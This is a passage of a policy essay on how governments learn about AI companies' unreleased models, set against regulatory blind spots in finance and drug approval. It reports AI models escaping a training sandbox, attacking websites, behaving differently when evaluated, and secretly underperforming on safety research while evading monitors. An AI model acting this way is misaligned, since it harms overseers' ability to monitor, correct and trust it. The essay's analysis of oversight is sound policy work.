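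Publication helps outsiders enforce the rules. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. No court has ruled on the accusation. The group could make it because OpenAI had published its commitments. Campaigners could not do the same for an internal model, because the summaries of its risk assessments go only to the state and are exempt from California's public records law.

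California's maximum fine is $1m per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company with the full set of duties. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Will the state laws last?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so displacing SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and says it will keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. The California bills it supports include one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. In August 2026, it also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A month earlier,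 OpenAI's models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

California has meanwhile used older powers. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed details of its models' security. A subpoena can cover internal models, as well as drafts and emails that no regular report would include. But Bonta needed a known incident to justify one, and in Australia, too, documents were compelled only after the harm was public.

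### Testing by agreement

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have agreements with AI companies to test some models before release. These tests are potentially the best source of information a government has, because its own staff run them and don't have to rely on a summary. But the company chooses which model to hand over and when, and its employees may have been using the model for months before the test. The tests also don't reveal whether the company has other models that it hasn't handed over.

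The tests may also mislead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. The paper compares only six arrangements, all rated by one person, and acknowledges that weak institutions and very capable models tend to occur together in the sample. Even so, the problem is a reason for an institute to ask for records of a model's ordinary internal use, where it had less reason to behave as if in a test.

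### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI of every kind.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is named as SpaceX in later announcements. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated the first version.

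The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the ones that Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

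Each company picks its own auditor. None of the dated commitments requires the auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Only a committee of the company's own board is named as receiving anything like a result. As with New York's bias audits, a company could pay for an audit and keep the result to itself. The White House could fix much of this by asking each auditor to send its full report to a government institute on the day the company gets it.

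OpenAI already had its own scheme. In November it named four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to work at its offices as assessors. These groups are known for finding unwelcome things. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which the accord's published deadlines don't cover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. An assessor with less access than an employee may not find out about a model that the company has not put in scope.

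The federal government has been firmer about incidents, at least in words. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the leaders of Trump's AI task force announced that reporting incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Curi and colleagues note that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

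### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet from a training environment that should have been closed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

The public heard about the event of 20 September about five days later, in a confusing way. Four days before the event, OpenAI had disclosed six earlier incidents and a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On Friday 25 September, it disclosed that it was reviewing several more, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon 2026) reported the pause the next day and said the decision to halt came only hours after Friday's disclosure. Readers would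 naturally have assumed that the website incidents caused the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* corrected this, since OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the separate event of 20 September.

OpenAI had warned the federal agencies whose websites were involved in the summer incidents. Nothing published so far shows whether OpenAI told any government about the event that caused the pause before it told the public. If OpenAI did report the event to California, the report would be confidential.

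It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the event. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and this had materially increased a catastrophic risk. If those conditions were met and OpenAI discovered the event the day it happened, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 October, four days after training resumed. New York's RAISE Act, which was not yet in force, would have set a 72-hour deadline that ended on 23 September, while training was still paused. Fifteen days is too long for an overseer that might want a say in whether training restarts.

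OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal during the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) A government that received this documentation would know about a model, and the case for its safety, long before release.

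### Models that may never come out

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to its more than two dozen sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

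OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't establish how common the worry is. But neither company disputed in its reply that such models exist. Before the article, a legislator might not have thought to ask about them, but now anyone can, so they have gone from what Pozen calls a deep secret to a shallow one.

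Anthropic's reply is also a good argument against rules that apply only once a model is released. If a company judges a model too dangerous to sell but still uses it for research, California never requires the public report, so the company produces the least paperwork about the model that most needs oversight.

### What the companies had not found out

Better reporting rules help governments learn only what companies already know. Anthropic's test model submitted its first visa application in May, but the company did not discover the incidents until late September. It told the State Department on 8 October, about two weeks later at most. Instant reporting would have removed that delay, but not the roughly four months during which the application went unnoticed.

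The rest of the delay came from not searching, or not searching well enough. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company that searches its logs once a year can report an incident a year after it happened and still comply. Companies also have a reason not to search, the same one that may lead a supplier not to test. It would be useful for all three laws to also require companies to search the logs of internal models every month and to report each search, even when it found nothing.

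By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, Duball reports. In these cases a model had bypassed security controls, might have disrupted a service, or had harmed a website in some other way. Outsiders sometimes reported such activity first. Transluce told reporters that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Condon wrote. The department may not have noticed the attempt either, since it found no evidence of any effect on its website.

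Sometimes a model's behaviour hides problems even from the company that built it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. No whistleblower or subpoena could have revealed the problem before OpenAI ran the comparison that uncovered it.

These cases weaken the suspicion that AI companies know everything and conceal it. That is only partly reassuring, because a company that takes months to notice what its models do outside the company can't reliably report how they are behaving internally.

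### Employees who might tell

Whistleblowing is a separate route to the facts, and probably the most important one for models that nobody outside the company knows about.

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a person in the company with authority to address the problem. Contracts can't take this right away, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, and much that is alarming about an internal model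 may be legal.

In August 2026, the EU began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act. This protection helps employees in the EU more than those in the United States.

Contracts can silence people even where the law would protect them. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms after journalists reported them. The threat may well have worked anyway, because few people would risk losing most of their savings.

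A more recent case is harder to judge. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by Duball, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for Redwood Research and METR, which were reviewing the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". That may be true, and a company that trains dangerous models has to be strict about how employees share information. SB 53 would probably not have protected them on these facts, because its list of people to whom employees may report does not include outside evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who deal with the new auditors will have noticed them. California could reduce the problem by adding auditors to the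 list.

### How much secrecy does security require?

The companies have better reasons for secrecy than the suppliers of fraud-scoring tools. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without any of the company's safeguards. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment might help an attacker or a later model trained on it. Foreign governments would like to know how far ahead the American companies are. The companies can also fairly object to sending the same file to offices in Sacramento, Albany, Washington and Brussels, because each copy could be stolen.

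Most of these reasons concern how a model works or how to attack it. An overseer could learn a good deal from more basic facts: that the model exists, how much computing power went into it, when staff began to use it, which systems it can reach, how it did in its latest tests and what has gone wrong. Nobody could build or steal a model with that list. A rival would still be interested to learn that the model exists and how it scored, which is a reason to keep the list confidential, but hardly a reason to keep it from the company's own national government.

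SB 53 already contains a workable compromise for published documents. A company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore tell that material was removed and ask for it.

When reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether the office that receives them reads them. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. Because the law covers so few companies, the summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. The office could still publish how many summaries of internal use it received from companies, how many were late, and how often it asked a follow-up question.

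The security argument for keeping models secret from the government is weakest for the models that frighten the companies' own employees. If a model is valuable to foreign spies and difficult to contain, the government has reason to help protect it from theft and to help contain it, but it can do neither if it doesn't know the model exists.

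## Did financial regulators repair their blind spots?

Financial regulators can license companies, examine their offices and demand their files, which few AI overseers can do, but before 2009 they still missed one of the largest frauds in history, the false reporting of a benchmark interest rate, and the build-up of risk that nearly destroyed the insurance group AIG. They have since partly repaired these blind spots. They now receive far more information about who owes what to whom, though the information took a decade to become useful. There is less evidence that two other repairs, personal responsibility for senior managers and rules on checking models, changed what regulators know. British and American authorities eased both in April 2026.

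### Madoff and the unsent letters

Bernard Madoff claimed to invest his clients' money but made none of the trades he reported. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money out of other clients' deposits, until he confessed in December 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992. The most detailed, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had conducted two investigations and three examinations without once checking Madoff's trades with an independent party (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

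In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time in response to separate warnings. Neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. This is a clear example of structural secrecy. Kotz found no evidence that personal ties to the Madoff family had influenced the examinations.

However, putting the complaints in one file would not have been enough. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, Madoff said that a certain firm cleared his trades, but the firm replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The assistant director who got the reply did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC's left hand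 doesn't know what its right hand is doing*, Madoff also gave examiners his account number at the central clearing house and assumed that they would call on Monday and catch him, but they didn't call.

The examinations made matters worse, much as the Ombudsman's report did in Australia, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. Kotz was considering recommendations that the SEC track every examination, record why it dropped a complaint, and check a sample of trades with outsiders whenever it received a specific allegation of fraud. The last recommendation would have done the most good, since one honest answer from the clearing house could have ended the fraud in 1992.

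### LIBOR and the warnings that had another explanation

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each bank submitted an estimate, and LIBOR was the average of the middle half. Lenders around the world used it to price mortgages and other contracts. During the financial crisis, a high estimate signaled that other banks distrusted the bank submitting it, so some banks submitted rates that were too low, a practice called lowballing.

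Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had many hints. Its internal auditors searched 17 million documents and emails for FSA (2013), read the roughly 97,000 that mentioned such rates, and found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could be read that way. Twenty-six referred to it directly, most of them from April to June 2008. The clearest were two telephone calls from Barclays about its own submissions.

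Staff had an innocent explanation for LIBOR's drift away from other rates. Banks had almost stopped lending to one another for some periods, so LIBOR would have drifted even if every bank had been honest. As late as October 2008, the International Monetary Fund still considered the dollar rate accurate. Setting LIBOR was not a regulated activity, and officials treated it as the business of the British Bankers' Association, which ran it, although the FSA's general conduct principles applied to the participating banks. Many of the warnings were a line or two in market updates sent to long lists of people, none of whom had the job of acting on them. The team supervising Barclays had four staff and half of a manager's time.

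The FSA may also have had a reason not to look, because exposing a bank's true borrowing costs could have started a run on it. In a January 2009 letter, its chief executive discouraged the competition authority from investigating LIBOR, partly because of possible "financial stability implications". Managers later told auditors that nobody had turned a blind eye, but the auditors could not settle the question. The letter looks like strategic ignorance, but by then the FSA was also helping the American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), get information from the banks, which counts against that interpretation.

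It would be unfair to judge the staff too harshly, because there were only 26 direct references among 97,000 documents, about one in 3,700, and the auditors, unlike the staff, knew what they were looking for. In its response, also FSA (2013), management accepted the findings but asked how much supervision is feasible. More careful reading would also have had limits. Some traders were manipulating LIBOR to profit from their own positions, and the auditors found no reference to this in any of the documents.

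### Swaps that no regulator could add up

A credit default swap is a contract in which the seller receives a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults. Before 2008, banks, funds and insurers made these contracts privately instead of on an exchange. By some estimates, the contracts covered more than $50 trillion of debt.

Williams (2009) testified for GAO in *Systemic Risk* that no American regulator had authority over everyone in the swaps market. Bank regulators could see the swaps of the banks they supervised. The SEC could prosecute fraud, but Congress had barred it from requiring records of most of these trades. New York's insurance department supervised insurers but not AIG Financial Products, the subsidiary that sold the swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company and examined the subsidiary after AIG's external auditor reported weak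 controls.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, reports suggested that up to $400bn of swaps might be affected. An industry registry later counted $72bn, which came to about $21bn in payments once each pair of firms had offset what they owed each other. The firms' own records were not much better. In September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had been waiting more than 30 days for 63% of their outstanding trade confirmations.

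People still disagree about how much this mattered. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the official inquiry into the crisis blamed AIG's near-collapse largely on poor risk management and deregulated swaps. Peter Wallison, a member of the inquiry, argued in dissent that the inquiry had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). Even if he is right, regulators trying to contain the crisis could not find out who owed money to whom.

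### Reporting every trade

The largest economies agreed in 2009 that firms should report all such contracts to central databases called trade repositories. Each report identifies the parties and gives the contract's type, size and price. American firms began reporting most kinds of swap around the start of 2013.

The early swap data was close to useless. CFTC commissioner O'Malia (2013) said in a speech, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, that the agency had told firms what to report but not in what format, so more than 70 dealers used more than 70 formats. Each swap had over a thousand data fields, many of them empty, and the CFTC's programs crashed when loading the data. Staff could not find the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose enormous positions had lost the bank about $6bn in 2012. In a later speech, covered in WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of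 Swap Data*, O'Malia said the CFTC still could not use the data to measure risk more than a year after reporting began.

Regulators made slow progress after that. In its *Review of OTC derivatives market reform* (2017), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, still found significant problems with the quality of the data and with combining it. The FSB reported in *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2018) that 21 of its 24 member jurisdictions had comprehensive reporting rules and that authorities were using the data for a wide range of tasks.

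The most revealing test came in March 2021, when Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed and cost the banks it traded with more than $10bn, according to the CFTC (2022). Archegos used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss, though the client does not own the share. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* explains that Archegos had similar swaps with at least ten firms, each of which could see little or nothing of its swaps with the others.

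Suppose a fund has $2bn of swaps on one company's shares with each of ten banks, and $1.5bn in cash. Each bank sees a $2bn position and a client who could easily cover the $200m loss from a 10% fall. But the fund would owe $200m to each of the ten banks at once, or $2bn in total, and could not pay. Each bank would then try to sell the same shares, pushing the price down further. Only somebody who could add up the ten positions would see the danger in advance.

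American regulators could not add up Archegos's swaps because Congress had split the market between two agencies. The CFTC oversees most swaps, while the SEC oversees swaps on the shares of single companies. Nine years after the CFTC's repositories opened, the SEC's were still not running, according to *Archegos, Trade Repositories and Initial Margin*, a blog post by the data company Clarus. The SEC's reporting rules took effect on 8 November 2021, seven months after Archegos collapsed, and require a report within 24 hours of a trade (Proskauer's *The SEC's Proposed Rule for Reporting Large Security-Based Swap Positions*).

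Europe already had derivatives reporting when Archegos collapsed, and a year later ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) showed that the EU markets regulator's data traced the steep rise in the firm's positions. Some European overseers could therefore have had the warning in their files beforehand, unread, like the annex at the hypothetical benefits agency's ministry. Risk managers interviewed for *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) doubted that such data would prevent a repeat, and the banks that most needed to know Archegos's total position could not see it. In December 2021 the SEC proposed that firms report unusually large positions directly, so that officials would not have to piece them together (Sidley's *SEC Proposes Expansive and Complex Reporting Regime for Security-Based Swap Users* (2022)).

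Unlike most of the reporting described so far, trade reporting can work even when one party to a trade is dishonest. The SEC (2022) accused Archegos's executives of misleading the banks, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. But the banks had their own records of the swaps, so a regulator collecting those would not have had to rely on Archegos.

### Making a named manager find out

In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the LIBOR scandal, complained that top British bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It proposed what became the Senior Managers Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and to most other financial firms from 2019.

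A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how the statements fit together, so that no important activity lacks an owner. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally for failing to take the steps that someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take them.

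This is a personal duty to inquire, so a manager can breach it by not knowing something that reasonable questions would have revealed. Senior managers must also tell their regulator anything it would reasonably expect to hear about, without waiting to be asked. If the police officials who knew about the bias in Britain's national face-search software had been under such a duty, one of them would have had to tell the data protection regulator.

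The case most relevant to AI involved a supplier to TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' soundness, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. An official in charge of the benefits agency's fraud tool would be in a similar position if they accepted the supplier's word that the tool was ready.

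Regulators have brought few such cases. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles for approving a misleading letter to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors. The small number of fines could mean that managers now behave better, or that regulators struggle to prove what was reasonable. The PRA's 2020 evaluation supports the first explanation, since about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a good effect on behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey did not measure whether the regulator learned of problems sooner.

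The April 2026 changes mostly reduce administration. They cover criminal record checks, the upkeep of statements and maps, and temporary cover for absent managers (FCA, *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*, 2026). The government also wants to shorten the deadline for approving a manager from three months to two, though the FCA already decides 94.7% of applications within two (FCA, 2026). Larger changes need legislation, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). So far, the regime still gives a named person a duty to find out.

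### Checking banks' models

In 2011, long before most governments thought about AI, American bank regulators told banks to keep an inventory of all their models and to have people independent of the developers check them. This guidance, known as SR 11-7, was not law, but examiners regularly cited it when they criticised a bank. On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

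The methods remain sensible. Validators examine whether a model's design is sound, compare its output with what later happened, and keep watching it as conditions change. They should have enough standing to force changes. A bank that buys a model may not get the code or data, but should still validate the model and monitor its results. The Bridges judgment required something similar of the police.

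The new version has much less force. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It describes an inventory as common industry practice and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew the examiners' handbook on model risk.

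The guidance covers ordinary machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applicants, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced its scoring model with an agent that read the same applications and recommended the same decisions, the guidance would no longer apply, though the bank would still have a general duty to manage risk. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so Robodebt's averaging would not have counted as a model.

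A validator following this guidance alone would also have little reason to count some of the harm to customers. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and its examples are the bank's own losses and errors. A fraud model that froze the accounts of 16% of honest customers who had moved home might look sound if few of them closed their accounts, although other laws protect those customers.

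The case of the London Whale, a JPMorgan trader, shows that such checks can fail under pressure. In January 2012 the bank's reviewers approved a new risk model for his unit just as the unit was exceeding its risk limit. The new model roughly halved the measured risk. About 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, worked on site at the bank, but they still depended on what it sent them. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left performance figures for the unit out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had tolerated the omission.

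### What AI overseers lack

Financial regulators could enforce these repairs because they controlled licences. A regulator that can refuse a licence, or refuse to approve a manager, seldom has to sue to get a document. In the United States and Britain, by contrast, no one needs a general licence to train an AI model or to use one to score benefit claims.

Resident examiners can ask a follow-up question the same afternoon, and over time learn which reports a company would rather not send. The nearest equivalent in AI is the group of outside assessors at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI chose them and sets the terms of their access.

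Swaps are also fairly standard, so regulators can describe millions of them in the same fields and add them up. AI systems vary much more, but their thresholds, error rates, software versions and dates could still go into common fields. The CFTC's experience suggests that an AI overseer should settle the format before it starts collecting data.

The second record is the hardest feature to copy. The other party to a real trade has a record of it, and usually so does a clearing house, which is why one telephone call could have exposed Madoff. No other party keeps its own record of a fraud score, but an overseer can sometimes find a substitute. If the supplier logs every score and the agency's payment system logs every suspension, a ministry could match the two. If 900 of 1,000 suspensions followed within a day of a score above 80, the ministry would have good reason to think that staff were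 treating the score as a decision, whatever the agency's policy was. A cloud provider's bills might serve as a second record of how much computing power an AI company used for training, unless the company has its own data centres.

### Does the paperwork protect anyone?

Financial firms have complained about these rules from the start. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) describes industry feedback that the Senior Managers Regime is broadly effective but "unnecessarily burdensome" in places. The complaint is self-interested, but regulators accepted enough of it to change the rules. The CFTC's thousand data fields also show that an overseer can impose a heavy burden and learn almost nothing.

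A more serious objection is that firms respond with documents designed to protect themselves. The FSA's *RBS fined £87.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* recounts that, during the LIBOR investigation, Royal Bank of Scotland assured the regulator in writing that its LIBOR controls were adequate when they were not. Such a document is worse than none if an official believes it. ISDA, the derivatives industry's association, makes a similar point about trade data in *Are financial regulators still flying blind when it comes to derivatives exposures?*, which warns of a "false sense of security".

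The objection is strongest against assurances, which take little effort to sign and are hard to check. It is much weaker against trade reports, because a false report will not match the other party's. The files that managers keep to prove they took reasonable steps fall in between. A manager may write a memo mainly for self-protection, but it still shows what they asked and when, and an investigator can compare it with the answer they received. Even so, an AI overseer with a limited budget would do better to collect test results and logs, which it can check, than signed statements that a system is safe.

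## Did drug regulators repair their blind spots?

Drug regulators, like financial regulators, control licences, and no company may sell a medicine until they have seen the evidence and approved it. They still had serious blind spots. The main repair was to require companies to announce each trial in advance and publish its results. Missing results are now much easier to notice, and companies probably report their results more honestly. However, the American regulator has apparently never fined anyone for withholding results.

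### Seroxat and the limits of a duty to report

In the 1990s the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested its antidepressant Seroxat (paroxetine) on children and teenagers. The trials did not show that it worked, and suggested that it increased suicidal thinking and behaviour. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), received the data only in May 2003, and promptly told doctors not to give Seroxat to anyone under 18. By then about 7,000 under-18s were taking it, according to Head of Legal, a lawyer's blog.

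Holmes Report's *GSK faces criticism over Paxil marketing* quotes an internal GSK document about releasing the data in a way that would "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The document recommended a full article on only one of five studies, the one with some favourable conclusions. GSK (2008) maintained that it had "acted properly and responsibly".

The MHRA investigated GSK for four and a half years. In March 2008 prosecutors concluded that they had no realistic prospect of a conviction because the law had been too weak, as Pink Sheet's *U.K. declines to prosecute GSK over paroxetine data* reports. European rules required a designated specialist at each company to report information about a medicine's risks and benefits. But the MHRA's lawyers thought this might cover only uses within the licence, and they considered Seroxat unlicensed for children, though doctors could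 prescribe it to them. On that reading, a company arguably had no duty to report dangers to patients taking a medicine outside its licence, the patients about whom regulators knew least. The legal blog Head of Legal criticised this reading as far too cautious, since the rules also covered any other information relevant to risk. Investigators could not get the missing information by questioning GSK's staff, who declined to be interviewed under caution. In October 2008 the MHRA announced an amendment to the regulations.

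McGoey (2007), in *The value of ignorance*, argues that the regulator gained from ignorance too. From interviews with its expert advisers, she concludes that officials used ignorance to escape liability for not disclosing side effects when they first learned of them. According to a summary on a campaigning blog (Fiddaman 2009, *MHRA did they fail to prosecute GSK*), her later article on the case with E. Jackson points out that the MHRA competed with other European regulators for licensing fees and wanted to protect its reputation.

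The evidence is much stronger against the company than against the regulator. GSK had the results, and overload can't explain why it kept most of them quiet, because the internal document gave a commercial reason. The MHRA acted quickly once it had the data, which one wouldn't expect of an agency that preferred not to know. Its dependence on fees gave it a motive, but that doesn't show anyone acted on it.

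### Ketek and the advisers who were not told

The American case concerned Ketek (telithromycin), an antibiotic made by Aventis. In 2001 outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worried about liver damage, asked for more safety data. For the resulting trial, Study 3014, Aventis enrolled more than 24,000 patients at 1,824 sites in under four months. The plan recommended 4 to 50 patients per site, but one doctor, Anne Kirkman-Campbell, enrolled 407, while another site in the same town enrolled 12. Aventis was paying Kirkman-Campbell $400 per patient, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'* (2007).

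FDA inspectors visited her in October 2002, and a criminal investigation followed. The Senate Finance Committee (2006) reconstructed what happened next. By 19 November, FDA reviewers had concluded that her data would have to be removed from the study. Six days before the advisers met in January 2003 to vote on Ketek, the review team's leader emailed the office director about problems at the three largest sites and asked how much to tell the advisers. The director replied that spending time on these issues at the meeting would not be "productive". The FDA and Aventis then presented the study with all 407 of her patients included. The advisers voted 11 to 1 to support Ketek for pneumonia and sinusitis, and 8 to 4 for bronchitis. Several learned about the problems only when the Senate committee wrote to them in 2006.

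Part of the problem was disorganization. The Senate Finance Committee (2007) found that the FDA had no system for tracking its criminal investigators' recommendations. One agent proposed a task force to find out how far the fraud extended. The FDA never formed one, and the agent's supervisors believed that senior management would deal with the matter.

Disorder doesn't explain the advisers' ignorance, because the team leader had asked the question in writing and the director had answered it. FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to protect the investigation, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. That would be a good reason not to name the doctor, but a poor reason to show the advisers her data. Some staff said they had no time to remove the data, yet they had known for seven weeks that they would have to. The FDA could also have postponed the meeting or told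 the advisers in confidence.

The silence may not have changed the outcome. The FDA did not follow the vote, inspected five more sites and eventually discarded the whole study. It approved Ketek in April 2004, relying mainly on side-effect reports from other countries. FDA staff could not remember the agency doing this for any other new antibiotic. After reports of liver damage, it withdrew approval for sinusitis and bronchitis in February 2007.

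*The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) uses Ketek to argue that regulators, doctors and manufacturers can all benefit from claiming to know less than the others. Aventis had an obvious reason to claim ignorance, because if it hadn't known about the fraud, it was a victim of it. A trial monitor testified that Aventis had known, and the company denied knowing before it submitted the study. Robert West, the FDA agent who first investigated, said that senior officials had blocked his request in 2002 to look into whether Aventis knew, according to Health Care Renewal's *Catastrophic failure more on Ketek* (2008). This is the best evidence of strategic ignorance at the FDA itself, but West did not know which officials had blocked the request, and nobody has established why.

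### How much was missing from the journals

Doctors had a much larger gap in their information. Companies must give the FDA the results of all their later-stage trials when they seek approval for a drug, but doctors saw only the results published in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the results given to the FDA with those published in journals for 12 antidepressants tested on 12,564 patients.

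| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) reported as successes. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were successes. This distortion is called publication bias when whole trials go missing, and outcome reporting bias when an article presents a failed trial as a success. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that the share of trials left unpublished varied by drug, from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion.

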